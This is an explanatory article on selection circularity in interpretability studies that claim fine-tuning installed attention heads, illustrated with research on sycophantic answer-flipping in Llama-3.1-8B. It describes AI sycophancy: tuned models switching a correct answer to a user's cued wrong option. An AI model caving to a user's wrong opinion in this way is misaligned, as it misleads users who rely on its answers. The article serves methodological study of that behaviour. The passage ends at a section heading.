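# Selection Circularity in Claims That Fine-Tuning Installed Attention Heads

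## The claim that tuning installed a set of attention heads

Selection circularity is a bias in studies of the internal workings of neural networks. It occurs when researchers use some data or behaviour to pick out parts of a network, then present the same data or behaviour as evidence about those parts. Neuroscientists call this mistake double dipping. In research on language models, it matters most for claims that further training gave a model a new internal mechanism.

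In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers then tune this base model with example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or reinforcement learning until it behaves as an assistant. The tuned model does some things that the base model did less or not at all, and some of them are unwelcome, such as sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. If the mechanism behind such a behaviour came from pretraining rather than tuning, changing the tuning data may do little about it.

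### A question, a cue and a flip

Suppose a model correctly answers D to a multiple-choice question, but picks B when the user adds "I think the answer is B". *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) calls the added sentence a cue, meaning text that points to one option without giving real evidence for it. An item is one question with two prompts, one without the cue and one with it. An item is a flip if the model answers correctly without the cue and picks the cued wrong option with it.

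The caving rate is the share of items the model answers correctly without the cue but flips on when the cue appears. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right on the plain prompt, and flips on 24 of those 80, has a caving rate of 30 percent. Studies use different denominators, so their rates are not always comparable. In some experiments, Gupta and colleagues instead measure the share of all cued prompts in a fixed set that the model answers with the cued option. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, try each of the three wrong options as the user's stated opinion and count the question if at least one of them changes the model's answer, so the model has three chances to cave on each question.

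### Attention heads, patching and ablation

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes text through a stack of layers. At every token position it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Each layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a weight for each position it can draw on, takes a weighted sum of the values it extracts from those positions, projects the result, and adds it to the residual stream. The weighted sum is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the queries Q and keys K determine the weights, V holds the values, and d is the dimension of the keys. The label L17H3 means head 3 of layer 17. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that recurs in this literature, has 1,024 heads.

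A head's attention weights are an unreliable guide to what it does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies in which experimenters could change attention patterns drastically without changing a model's predictions. But the heads in a layer compute independently, so a researcher can test one by altering it, leaving the others running, and checking whether the answer changes.

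Activation patching is the more precise way to do this. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs, which in the running example are:

1. Run the model on the uncued prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the cued prompt and record the scores of the answer letters.
3. Run the cued prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head, say L17H3, with the output stored in the first run. Everything downstream of L17H3 proceeds as usual.

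Both sycophancy studies overwrite the head's output only at the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model produces its answer. The cue makes one prompt longer than the other, so the two are aligned at their ends.

The usual yardstick is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities, and here the quantity of interest is the logit of D minus the logit of B. The head effect is then

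effect = (patched − cued) / (uncued − cued)

with each term a logit difference. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it brought back the full uncued preference for D. Some invented numbers for a single item:

| Run | Logit of D | Logit of B | D minus B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncued | 14.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 1 by definition |
| Cued | 11.0 | 13.0 | −2.0 | 0 by definition |
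| Cued, L17H3 patched | 11.8 | 12.3 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cued, L9H11 patched | 11.0 | 12.9 | −1.9 | 0.02 |
| Cued, L17H3 and three other heads patched | 12.6 | 11.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Patching L17H3 moves the difference by 1.5 out of a possible 6.0, a score of 0.25, but the model still answers B. Gupta and colleagues score a patch by recovery, the fraction of flips whose answer returns to the correct option, so L17H3 scores zero on this item. If the cued difference had started at −0.3, the same change of 1.5 would have received the full score. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer continuous measures such as the logit difference for ranking heads. They also warn about the main weakness of the logit difference: a patch that damages the model pulls all the answer scores together and so shrinks the wrong answer's lead. In the invented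 case, damage that left D and B tied would score (0 + 2)/6, or 0.33, without restoring anything. The two answer scores therefore need to be checked separately.

Ablation does not require a paired prompt. The researcher sets L17H3's output on the cued prompt to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and measures how far the answer moves. If the difference rises from −2.0 to −0.8, the effect on the same scale is 0.20. Chen and colleagues explain why the two methods can rank heads differently. The cued and uncued prompts differ only in the stated opinion, so a patch replaces only the part of the head's output that varies with the opinion. Ablation removes everything the head contributes, including anything unrelated to the user's opinion. An ablation result is therefore hard to interpret until the researcher has ablated the same head on the uncued prompt. If the difference there collapses from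 4.0 to 0.5, the head was helping to answer the question even when no opinion was stated.

One-at-a-time tests of either kind can also miss heads. If two heads each carry the cue strongly enough to flip the answer alone, resetting either one leaves the other in place, so both score near zero. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related problem with backup heads, which take over part of a job when a researcher disables the head that normally does it.

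### The select-then-test workflow

The routine for finding important components is older than the sycophancy work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes it as choosing a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, deciding on the units to study, and patching repeatedly to discard the units that do not matter. With a tuned model, the researcher usually collects flips from the model, scores every head by patching it on those flips, and keeps the top k. They then patch or ablate those k heads together to confirm that the set matters, and finally measure the same heads in the base model and compare.

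The choice of k, the number of heads selected, is mostly convention. Gupta and colleagues scan a band of middle layers and patch the top eight or sixteen heads together, while Chen and colleagues keep the ten strongest in each of two groups of layers. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), Manav Pandey ranks heads separately for sycophancy and for lying and compares the top fifteen of each list. He also found per-head patching intractable on his hardware for models of 32 billion parameters and up, which is one reason researchers look for shortcuts. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, scoring all 1,024 heads on 40 flips takes 40,960 patched runs.

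Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which sweeps over components to generate hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, which tests an existing hypothesis. The ranking step is exploratory. Using its output as confirmation too is a problem, and how serious it is depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

### Four claims that the workflow is asked to support

The most modest conclusion is that the heads matter in the tuned model. Choosing them on the tuned model is reasonable here, because the claim is only about that model. The claim still needs an intervention that changes the tuned model's answers on items that were not used to rank the heads. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how models integrate evidence, chooses heads on separate blocks of conversations, so that selection and evaluation never share a trial. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks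 for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, and that the effect carries over to held-out examples. Even then, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, a successful patch shows that intervening on these heads is sufficient to shift the output, and other sets of heads might do equally well. The patch also doesn't establish what the heads are for. A head may matter for sycophancy because it matters for nearly everything, so *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) scores each head by the damage its removal does to the target task minus the largest damage it does to any other task tested.

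A stronger conclusion is that these heads matter more than other heads do. This is true by construction on the items used to rank the heads, because the top k are the heads that scored highest there. On fresh items, the claim needs a comparison group. A few heads drawn at random from the whole model make a weak one, since they may sit in layers where no head has much influence on the answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) instead draws alternatives to each selected head from the same layer, assembles 200 control sets of the same size as the selected set, and runs every set through the same intervention on the same held-out prompts.

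The claim that the heads matter more in the tuned model than in the base model requires measuring each head in both models, on items and in a prompt format that favour neither. The formula above also divides by the amount the cue moves the model, which is a problem when that amount is small. If the cue moves the base model only from 1.0 to 0.8, the denominator is 0.2, and a random change of 0.1 in the patched run appears as an effect of 0.50. Normalised effects from a base model that hardly responds to the cue are therefore close to meaningless, in either direction.

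The claim that tuning installed attention heads appears in print in strong forms. *Thinking Sparks! (2025)*, a study of reasoning models, concludes that post-training "sparks the emergence of novel, functionally specialized attention heads". Installing a head's role means creating it. Tuning might instead amplify a role the head already had, or leave the role unchanged and alter when the model uses it. The head's effect could grow in any of these cases. To support installation, a study has to show that the head did not play the role in the base model, under conditions in which the base model could have displayed the behaviour at all. It also has to show that the change is in the head itself. A head's effect depends on its own weights, on what earlier layers feed into it and on how later layers respond to its output, so the effect could double while the head's weights stay the same. Ranking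 heads on the tuned model cannot separate these possibilities, but moving weights or activations between the two models can begin to do so.

### Where selection enters

In a comparison between a tuned model and its base model, selection circularity means that researchers chose the evidence using results from the tuned model but not from the base model. The choice of heads, items, and model or prompt format can each introduce it.

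A head can rank near the top in the tuned model because it matters in both models, because it happens to matter more in the tuned one, or because noise on the items used for ranking raised its score. Only heads of the first kind keep their full strength when the researcher measures them in the base model. The chosen heads will therefore tend to look weaker there, even if tuning strengthened as many heads as it weakened and the average head did not change. Ranking heads on the base model would reverse the bias. The size of the bias depends mainly on how noisy the head scores are and how closely the heads' true effects agree between the two models.

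Selecting the questions introduces a version of the same problem before anyone analyzes a head. Chen and colleagues note that, before any patch, every example in their cued condition "is sycophantic by construction", because they kept only questions on which the model gave in. This is fine for studying that model, but it can bias a comparison between models. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each give in on 30 of the same 100 questions, 20 of them shared. On the 30 questions where the tuned model gives in, its rate is 100 percent and the base model's is 67 percent, although the two are equally easy to mislead.

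Prompt format is the easiest of the three to overlook. Tuned models read conversations through a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns with special markers, and base models usually haven't been trained on it. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the base models they tested rarely answered correctly in that format, which leaves few items that could flip. A test run only in chat format can therefore make the base model look resistant to the cue when it is mostly failing to answer the question. The comparison model also matters, because some studies use "base" for an instruction-tuned checkpoint from which a later stage of training started. If the heads are already in that checkpoint, the later stage did not install them, but an earlier round of tuning might have.

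## How choosing the heads biases the comparison

Neuroscientists had this problem before interpretability researchers did. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures a signal related to neural activity in roughly 100,000 small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers usually draw their conclusions from a small group of voxels, called a region of interest, and often choose that group by searching the scan for voxels that respond as their hypothesis predicts. Interpretability researchers do the same when they search for the attention heads that respond most strongly to a cue.

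### Double dipping in brain imaging

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues reviewed all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one case of double dipping in 57 of them, or 42 percent, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The researchers did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because the distortion may be small and a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result.

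To see how large the bias can get, they ran widely used analyses on data that contained no effect. They started with a real experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scanning runs, they selected every voxel in one part of the brain whose response differed between any two conditions. They split the runs only after this selection, fitting a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier could distinguish the object categories, and also the two tasks, with over 90 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent. Then they put random numbers through the same steps and got equivalent results.

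Choosing the voxels without the test runs brought accuracy on the random numbers down to chance. On the real recordings, the task result also fell to chance, while the category result fell to about 75 percent and stayed significant. Splitting the data into training and test runs had not prevented the bias, because the test runs had already been used to choose the voxels. A researcher who ranks heads on all the items and then reports results on a "test" half of them has the same problem.

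Their second demonstration is closer to the comparison of two models. They simulated a scan of 18,000 voxels under four conditions, A to D, in which a central region of 100 voxels responded equally to A and B and not at all to C and D. After adding noise, they searched for voxels that responded more to A than to D, with a strict correction for the number of voxels tested. The search found the right place, but when they averaged the same data over the region it had found, the region seemed to respond more to A than to B. In 100 runs of the simulation, the difference between A and B was significant at the 5 percent level in 20 runs and at the 1 percent level in 9, where a valid test would average 5 and 1 such runs. The difference disappeared when they used independent data to define the region.

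The distortion comes from voxels at the edges of the region, which can be included because noise raised their reading for A or lowered their reading for D. The selection did not use B, so the noise in B averages out across the chosen voxels, but the noise in A does not. Likewise, if A is the tuned model and B is the base model, choosing heads for their strong effects in the tuned model biases the comparison toward finding stronger effects there.

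Correcting for multiple testing does not remove this bias. The dead salmon study, a better-known case from the same year, involved a different mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how researchers showed a dead fish in a scanner photographs of people in social situations and got "significant" voxels because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of voxels tested. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did make that correction, and the size of the response was still wrong. Similarly, a researcher can correct for testing 1,024 heads, correctly conclude that sixteen of them matter, and still overstate how much they matter.

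Their rule is that the results must be statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. If the effect is absent, the way the voxels were chosen must not make the results more likely to show it. One way to meet the rule is to analyse the chosen voxels on independent data. Another is to choose voxels by a criterion unrelated to the test, such as a large response to A and B together when the test compares A with B. This second method can fail if the experiment contains more data for A than for B. The estimate for B is then noisier, so choosing on the sum favours voxels where noise happened to raise the estimate for B, which biases the test towards B. Choosing heads by their summed effect in two models would likewise bias the comparison towards the model with fewer usable items.

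*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives an example with the same before-and-after structure as fine-tuning. Researchers record a population of neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then split the neurons by their initial activity and find that the less active ones became more active and the more active ones became less active. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because a neuron that happened to have a low first reading will usually have a higher second one.

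### The dispute over how much it matters

The argument that followed was mainly about which published analyses suffered from this mechanism, and how badly; few people disputed the mechanism itself. According to the review *Personality influences the neural responses to viewing facial expressions of emotion*, Vul and colleagues (2009) set off much of the argument by claiming that reported correlations between brain activity and personality were "puzzlingly high", given how unreliably scanners measure brain activity and questionnaires measure personality. They attributed the high correlations to researchers keeping only the voxels that passed a threshold in a first analysis, then running the second analysis on the same data.

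*Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010) reports its five authors' separate answers to fourteen questions and the points on which they agreed. Edward Vul guessed that a third to a half of published fMRI papers contained some slight distortion. Thomas Nichols thought that circularity produced few false positives but often inflated effect sizes, and that the inflation shrinks to nothing as the true effect grows relative to its standard deviation. Martin Lindquist considered a circular estimate tolerable, with a warning attached, in a study meant only to show that a region responds at all, but not in one meant to measure how strongly. Kriegeskorte thought journals should "never" accept circular analyses, with narrow exceptions. All five agreed that slight distortions are common, that severe ones are less so, and that circular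 estimates are not useful measures of effect size.

Under Lindquist's distinction, the claim that tuning installed a set of heads is the problematic kind, because it compares the heads' strength in two models and so depends on effect sizes.

The five also disagreed about what makes data independent. Nichols objected that two scans of the same person are not independent for conclusions about people in general, because that person's peculiarities show up in both. Kriegeskorte distinguished independent measurement noise, which a second scan supplies, from independent variation between people, which requires scanning new people. Similarly, testing the same tuned model on a second batch of questions gives new noise, but the results still reflect anything peculiar to that model.

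Kriegeskorte and colleagues expect the distortion to grow with the number of candidates, and to be larger when the chosen ones need not be adjacent. A model has far fewer heads than a scan has voxels, which should reduce the distortion. But a brain region is usually a connected block, which limits how closely a search can follow the noise, while the top sixteen heads can come from anywhere in the layers searched. Small samples make the distortion worse. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* reports simulations in which whole-brain searches with about 30 participants almost always produced a few strong, isolated spots, whatever the true effects were. By the same reasoning, finding a handful of dominant heads in a ranking on a few dozen flips is weak evidence that the behaviour depends on only a handful of heads.

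### The noise part and the model-choice part

In the simulated scan, the region's true responses to A and B were equal, so the measured difference between them was entirely noise. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes weights throughout the network, so the true effects of individual heads also differ between the base and tuned models.

Both sources of difference lead to regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme score on one measure to be less extreme on another. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains this while criticising psychology studies that select participants who scored at or below chance on an awareness test and show that they still perform above chance on another task. Measurement errors roughly cancel across a whole group, but not in a group chosen for extreme scores, because people whose errors pushed their scores toward that extreme were more likely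 to be chosen. If both measures are in standard deviations from their averages, the expected second score is the first score times the correlation between them. In his simulation of 200 participants, with a correlation of 0.28, the quarter with the highest awareness scores averaged 1.22 on awareness and 0.33 on performance. Shanks stresses that regression occurs even without measurement error, as long as the two true scores are not perfectly correlated.

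A similar calculation works for heads. Let T be a head's true effect in the tuned model and B its true effect in the base model, where the true effect is the average a researcher would get from unlimited items of the same kind. The numbers in the rest of this section are illustrations, not measurements of any model, and they rest on four assumptions:

- Across all heads, T and B both average zero and have the same spread, so tuning did not strengthen or weaken the average head.
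- The correlation between T and B is rho. A rho of 1 means that every head kept exactly its old effect.
- A measured effect is the true effect plus noise, and the noise in one measurement has nothing to do with the true effects or with the noise in any other measurement. The reliability r is the share of the variation in measured effects that is real difference between heads.
- Effects and noise follow bell curves.

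Suppose a researcher chooses a head because its measured effect in the tuned model is s. Only a share r of the variation between measured effects is real, so the best estimate of the head's true effect is r·s, and the remaining (1 − r)·s is noise that happened to favour it. Noise on new items averages zero, so measuring the head again in the tuned model should give r·s on average. A head whose true tuned effect is T has an expected effect of rho·T in the base model. The noise that helped the head get chosen carries no information about the base model, so the head's expected effect there is rho·r·s.

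Suppose the chosen heads have a measured effect of s = 0.12, with r = 0.8 and rho = 0.7. Their expected effects are:

- 0.12 in the tuned model, on the items used to choose them
- 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096 in the tuned model, on new items
- 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.067 in the base model

A researcher who compares the first figure with the third will find that the heads are 1.8 times as strong after tuning. If the researcher measures again on new items, the ratio will be 1.4. The average head has not changed in either case.

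The formulas are standard elsewhere. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of methods in health research, lists eight studies that propose corrections for regression to the mean. Several of these corrections shrink the observed value towards the population average by the correlation between the first and second measurements. Here that correlation is r for two measurements of the tuned model, and rho·r for one measurement of each model.

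The gap of 0.053 between the first and third figures has two parts. The noise part is 0.024, and new items remove it. The model-choice part is 0.029, and it remains, because the researcher chose the heads for being strong in one model and not in the other. As ratios, the noise part multiplies the apparent strengthening by 1/r and the model-choice part multiplies it by 1/rho. More items improve only the first of these. Noise variance falls in proportion to the number of items, so if 40 items give a reliability of 0.8, other numbers of items would give the following ratios of tuned to base effect:

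| Items used to rank the heads | r | Ratio if rho = 0.7 | Ratio if rho = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.86 | 2.11 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.32 |
| 160 | 0.94 | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 640 | 0.98 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Any number, then measured again on new items | – | 1.43 | 1.05 |

If rho is 0.7, a study with 640 items, or one that holds items out, still reports heads that are more than 40 percent stronger after tuning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which standard statistical practice can handle, from a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, and this distinction fits the two parts of the bias. A precise figure for heads chosen on the tuned model still describes heads selected that way, while the claim is about what tuning did.

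The gap on new items is real, and it is correct to say that tuning strengthened the chosen heads, by 0.029 each on average. But under these assumptions the gains and losses across all heads sum to zero. If the researcher chose 16 of the 1,024 heads in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, their total gain of 0.46 comes with a total loss of 0.46 over the other 1,008, or less than 0.0005 per head, which is too small to notice without looking for it. Much of that loss falls on heads that were strong in the base model and that the search had no reason to pick. Choosing heads on the base model instead reverses the result, with an effect of 0.096 in the base model and 0.067 in the tuned one, and the researcher would conclude that tuning had weakened the mechanism by 30 percent.

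The gap also gives no information about the content of the training. Tuning on cooking recipes would give the same 1.4 if it moved head effects around by the same amount without changing their average or spread. Evaluations of health programmes face a similar problem. Patients who enrol because they had an unusually bad year tend to do better the next year whether or not the programme works, and *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that this improvement is easily mistaken for a programme effect when there is no equivalent comparison group.

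### Choosing heads by how much they changed

The bias gets worse if a researcher ranks heads by their tuned effect minus their base effect and keeps those with the largest gains. Subtracting the base model looks like a natural remedy when the question is what tuning changed, but it means the researcher selects heads by the same quantity that the study reports.

It also adds noise. The difference between two measurements contains the noise of both, while much of the real variation between heads cancels out because the two models share it. The reliability of the difference is

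r(1 − rho) / (1 − rho·r)

which for r = 0.8 and rho = 0.7 is 0.24/0.44, or 0.55. A measured gain of 0.12 therefore corresponds to a true gain of only about 0.065. The two models also get more similar as rho rises, so the reliability of the difference falls. At rho = 0.95 and r = 0.8 it is 0.17, and five-sixths of the measured gain would vanish on new items.

To compare the selection rules on equal terms, take the top 16 of 1,024 heads under each. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* gives the ingredients in its treatment of patients who enter a trial above a cut-off. If a is the cut-off in standard deviations above the average, then φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)) is the average position of everyone above it, where φ is the height of the bell curve at a and Φ is the share of cases below a. The top 16 of 1,024 lie above a = 2.15 and average 2.5 standard deviations. The earlier s of 0.12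 then corresponds to measured head effects with a standard deviation of 0.048, and the rest follows from the same assumptions:

| Rule for choosing 16 heads | Tuned effect, new items | Base effect, new items | Gap on ranking items | Gap on new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest measured effect in the tuned model | 0.096 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.029 |
| Largest measured effect in the base model | 0.067 | 0.096 | −0.053 | −0.029 |
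| Largest measured gain, tuned minus base | 0.031 | −0.031 | 0.113 | 0.061 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking heads by gain instead of by their effect in the tuned model doubles the gap, both on the ranking items and on new ones. Ranking by effect in the tuned model selects heads that were already fairly strong before tuning, which would suggest that tuning amplified them. Ranking by gain selects heads whose average effect was slightly negative before tuning and positive after it. A researcher would expect this pattern if tuning had installed the heads, but here it appears even though head effects have the same average and spread in both models.

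Researchers can make the same mistake without choosing any heads. For example, a paper might plot each head's tuned effect against its gain to show that tuning most strengthened the heads that matter most. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe this problem for neurons. The activity after a manipulation appears on both axes, so noise that raises it raises the neuron's value on both. For heads, the expected correlation is the square root of (1 − rho·r)/2, which is 0.47 in the running example and 0.71 if the measurements are pure noise. Taking the tuned effect from one set of items and the gain from another lowers the 0.47 to 0.26. The correlation stays above zero because a head that is strong in the tuned model is more likely than not to have gained.

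### When the bias is negligible

Selection has little effect on the ratio when r and rho are both close to 1. With both at 0.98, the expected ratio is 1.04 on the ranking items and 1.02 on new ones, so selection could not explain a published ratio of 3. With both at 0.5, selection alone would produce a ratio of 4 on the ranking items, more than the published 3. A reader therefore needs some idea of r and rho to judge a reported ratio, and a study can estimate both. The agreement between head scores from two separate sets of items gives r. If both models have the same reliability, the correlation between their measured scores is rho·r, so dividing it by r gives rho. For example, if r = 0.8, a raw correlation of 0.56 between the two models implies a true correlation of 0.7, so the raw figure exaggerates how much tuning rearranged the heads.

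There is some evidence that rho is often high. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) scores every head on measures such as how much attention it pays to the first token and how small its average output is. On every measure, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had score distributions closest to those of their own base models. But this compares whole distributions, not individual heads. If tuning had shuffled the same scores among different heads, the distributions would match exactly and rho would be near zero. The scores also describe general properties, which a head can keep while its effect on one behaviour changes.

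The bell-curve assumption probably overstates the effect of noise on the strongest heads. Most heads in a real model have almost no effect on a given behaviour, and a few have large ones. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, a head with a true effect of 0.40 will rank first regardless of noise, and its measured effect will be about right, as Nichols argued about large effects. The heads near the bottom of the chosen set, such as the ninth or the sixteenth, are like the voxels at the edge of the region, and noise may well have decided which of them were included. Noise is therefore a smaller problem for a study that picks four heads with effects far above the rest than for one that picks sixteen from a smooth slope. Whether the choice of model is also a smaller problem depends on how much tuning changed other heads. In the running example, true changes between the two models have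 a standard deviation of 0.033, so a change from 0.02 to 0.40 in one head would be far larger than reshuffling could explain.

Assuming that the average effect is zero makes little difference. If the average head has an effect of 0.01 in both models, the effects shrink toward 0.01 instead of zero, and the ratio on new items falls from 1.43 to 1.37.

The assumption of equal spread matters more, because tuning might really have made head effects larger overall. Galton's study of heights, the standard example of regression to the mean, shows how to account for a difference in spread. In the version in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, parents' and children's heights have a correlation of 0.5 and standard deviations of 2 and 2.8 inches, respectively. The slope is therefore 0.5 × 2.8/2 = 0.7, and parents who are 2 inches above average have children who are 1.4 inches above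 average. For heads, the expected base effect becomes rho·r·s times the spread of true effects in the base model divided by the spread in the tuned model. If tuning enlarged the spread by a quarter, the chosen heads' expected base effect would be 0.054, and the ratio on new items would be 1.8.

Two models with equal spreads and a rho of 0.56 would give the same 1.8. A researcher cannot tell a general strengthening from a reshuffle by looking only at the chosen heads, but can by comparing the spread of effects across all the heads, provided they measure both models equally reliably and on a common scale. That comparison involves no selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also recommend starting with an analysis of everything, and allow a selective one only if the full analysis would not answer the question.

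## Choosing heads on the tuned model, the base model or both

Comparing the spread of effects across all heads avoids the selection problem, but most researchers want to name a few heads and say what tuning did to them, so they have to decide how to choose those heads. They usually rank heads on the tuned model. They can also rank heads on the base model, rank them on each model separately and compare the lists, pool the two lists, use a list fixed before training began, or choose heads by a property that does not involve the behaviour.

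### How each choice leans

In the previous section's running example, where tuning only reshuffled head effects, the choices give these averages for sixteen heads measured on new items:

| How the researcher chooses the heads | Effect in the tuned model | Effect in the base model | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on the tuned model | 0.096 | 0.067 | "installed" or "amplified" |
| Rank on the base model | 0.067 | 0.096 | "reused" |
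| Rank each model, measure each on its own list | 0.096 | 0.096 | neither, if both rankings are equally reliable |
| Pool the two lists | about 0.08 | about 0.08 | neither, if both rankings are equally reliable |
| Use a list fixed on the starting model before training | 0.067 | 0.096 | "reused" |
| Use a property unrelated to the behaviour | the same in both | the same in both | neither |

Ranking heads on the tuned model exaggerates what tuning did, but only this ranking can find heads that tuning created, because they have no effect in the base model. If tuning had installed a dozen strong heads, researchers who ranked on the base model would report only heads that already mattered before tuning, and might conclude that tuning reused an existing mechanism.

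Ranking heads on the base model is more useful for testing amplification. It biases the chosen heads toward looking weaker after tuning, so selection cannot explain an apparent increase in their strength.

Ranking each model's heads separately and comparing the best ones treats the two models alike if the rankings are equally reliable. They often aren't, because the base model may have fewer usable items. If the base ranking in the example had a reliability of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the base model's top sixteen heads would average 0.076 on new items, and tuning would seem to have made the best heads 1.3 times as strong. On the items used for ranking, the base model's best heads would instead seem stronger, because noise would raise their average to about 0.15, against 0.12 in the tuned model.

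To pool the lists fairly, a researcher should take the same number of heads from each model. If they instead take the highest scores across both models, the model with the larger or noisier effects will supply most of the list.

### The opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Chen and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and published enough figures to estimate how much of their result comes from selection. They found that a stated opinion reaches the last token of the prompt several layers before the model retrieves an answer, so they studied two groups of heads. The early heads, in layers 0 to 16, include those that carry the opinion, which they call opinion heads. They scored the early heads by patching from the uncued prompt into the cued one. The late heads, in layers 17 to 31, retrieve the answer. For these they used a prompt with no opinion in it, in which the correct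 option had swapped letters with a wrong one, so a model that understood the question would also change its letter.

They scored every head in both models, and reported the following:

| | Early heads | Late heads |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads in the group | 544 | 480 |
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between the two models' effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope, instruct effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
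| Average effect of the ten strongest, instruct model | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Average effect of the same ten, base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |

The ten strongest early heads are 2.3 times as strong in the instruct model as in the base model, while the late heads are unchanged. Chen and colleagues concluded that later training amplified the heads carrying the opinion rather than installing the mechanism from scratch.

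They do not say which prompts they used to rank the ten heads. Their plot marks the top ten by the plotted effects, which they computed on the questions usable for both models. They describe no held-out set, so the ranking and the averages seem to come from the same questions. The 2.3 therefore probably includes both noise and the effect of choosing heads on the instruct model.

Chen and colleagues do not estimate how much of the ratio comes from selection, but their figures allow a rough calculation. It assumes that they chose the ten heads on the instruct model, that they used the same questions for ranking and averaging, that the average head has an effect near zero, and that a straight line describes how the two models' effects are related. If the spread of effects were equal in both models, selection alone would produce a ratio of 1 divided by the measured correlation:

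- early heads: 1/0.68 = 1.5, against a published ratio of 2.3
- late heads: 1/0.96 = 1.04, against a published ratio of 1.01

Selection could therefore explain all of the late result and a good part of the early one. For the early heads, equal spread predicts a base effect of 0.68 × 0.116, or 0.079, but Chen and colleagues measured 0.051. Selection would account for 0.037 of the total gap of 0.065, leaving 0.028. If they instead took the ten heads from their main experiment, which worded the opinion differently, the ranking would share less noise with the averages and selection would explain somewhat less.

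The slope gives a second estimate, and it involves no selected heads at all. As with Galton's heights, the slope reflects both the correlation and the difference in spread, so dividing it by the correlation gives the ratio of the spreads:

- early heads: 1.33/0.68 = 1.96
- late heads: 1.01/0.96 = 1.05

The measured effects of the early heads are nearly twice as spread out in the instruct model as in the base model. Equal spread would have given a slope of 0.68, so the published slope of 1.33 is about double what reshuffling alone would produce. The published slope also implies that if Chen and colleagues had chosen heads that were strong in the base model, those heads should have been about 1.33 times as strong in the instruct model, even though choosing them that way works against finding an increase.

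Noise could also widen the spread of scores, but noise that is independent in the two models cannot explain a difference this large. The variance of the instruct scores is 3.8 times that of the base scores. If the true spreads were equal, at most 26 percent of the instruct variance could be real, and the correlation between the two models' scores could not exceed the square root of 0.26, or 0.51. The published correlation is 0.68. This argument is strong but not conclusive, because the noise is probably not fully independent. The researchers used the same questions for both models, and an odd question can affect both.

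The straight-line assumption fits the strongest heads less well. With a correlation of 0.68 and a spread ratio of 1.96, the line predicts a base effect of 0.040 for the ten heads, but the measured effect was 0.051. If the effects followed bell curves with that correlation, only about three heads would appear on both top-ten lists, but seven did. A few heads seem to stand well above the rest in both models, as in the case where Nichols expected little inflation. The ten heads are about 1.5 times as strong as selection alone would predict, and the spread across all early heads suggests a factor of nearly 2. Both estimates indicate some amplification, but less than the headline 2.3.

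It is harder to tell whether tuning only amplified heads that already had an effect in the base model. Three of the instruct model's ten strongest early heads are missing from the base model's top ten. If those three had no effect in the base model, the other seven would average 0.073 there. If all ten also had equal effects in the instruct model, tuning would have made seven heads 1.6 times as strong and installed three. But the averages are also consistent with tuning strengthening all ten by the same factor. Only the heads' individual scores can distinguish these cases, and those scores would need to come from questions that were not used to choose the heads.

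The effects are shares of the total shift that the cue causes in each model, so doubling a head's effect means that it accounts for twice as large a share of the shift, not that it writes a signal twice as large. Chen and colleagues gave both models the same wording for the opinion, but the base model received it as plain text and the instruct model received it in its chat template. The factor of 1.5 to 2 that remains after allowing for selection therefore combines the effects of training and format. They made this comparison only for Llama, so the result can't be checked against a second pair of models.

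### Separate searches and overlapping lists

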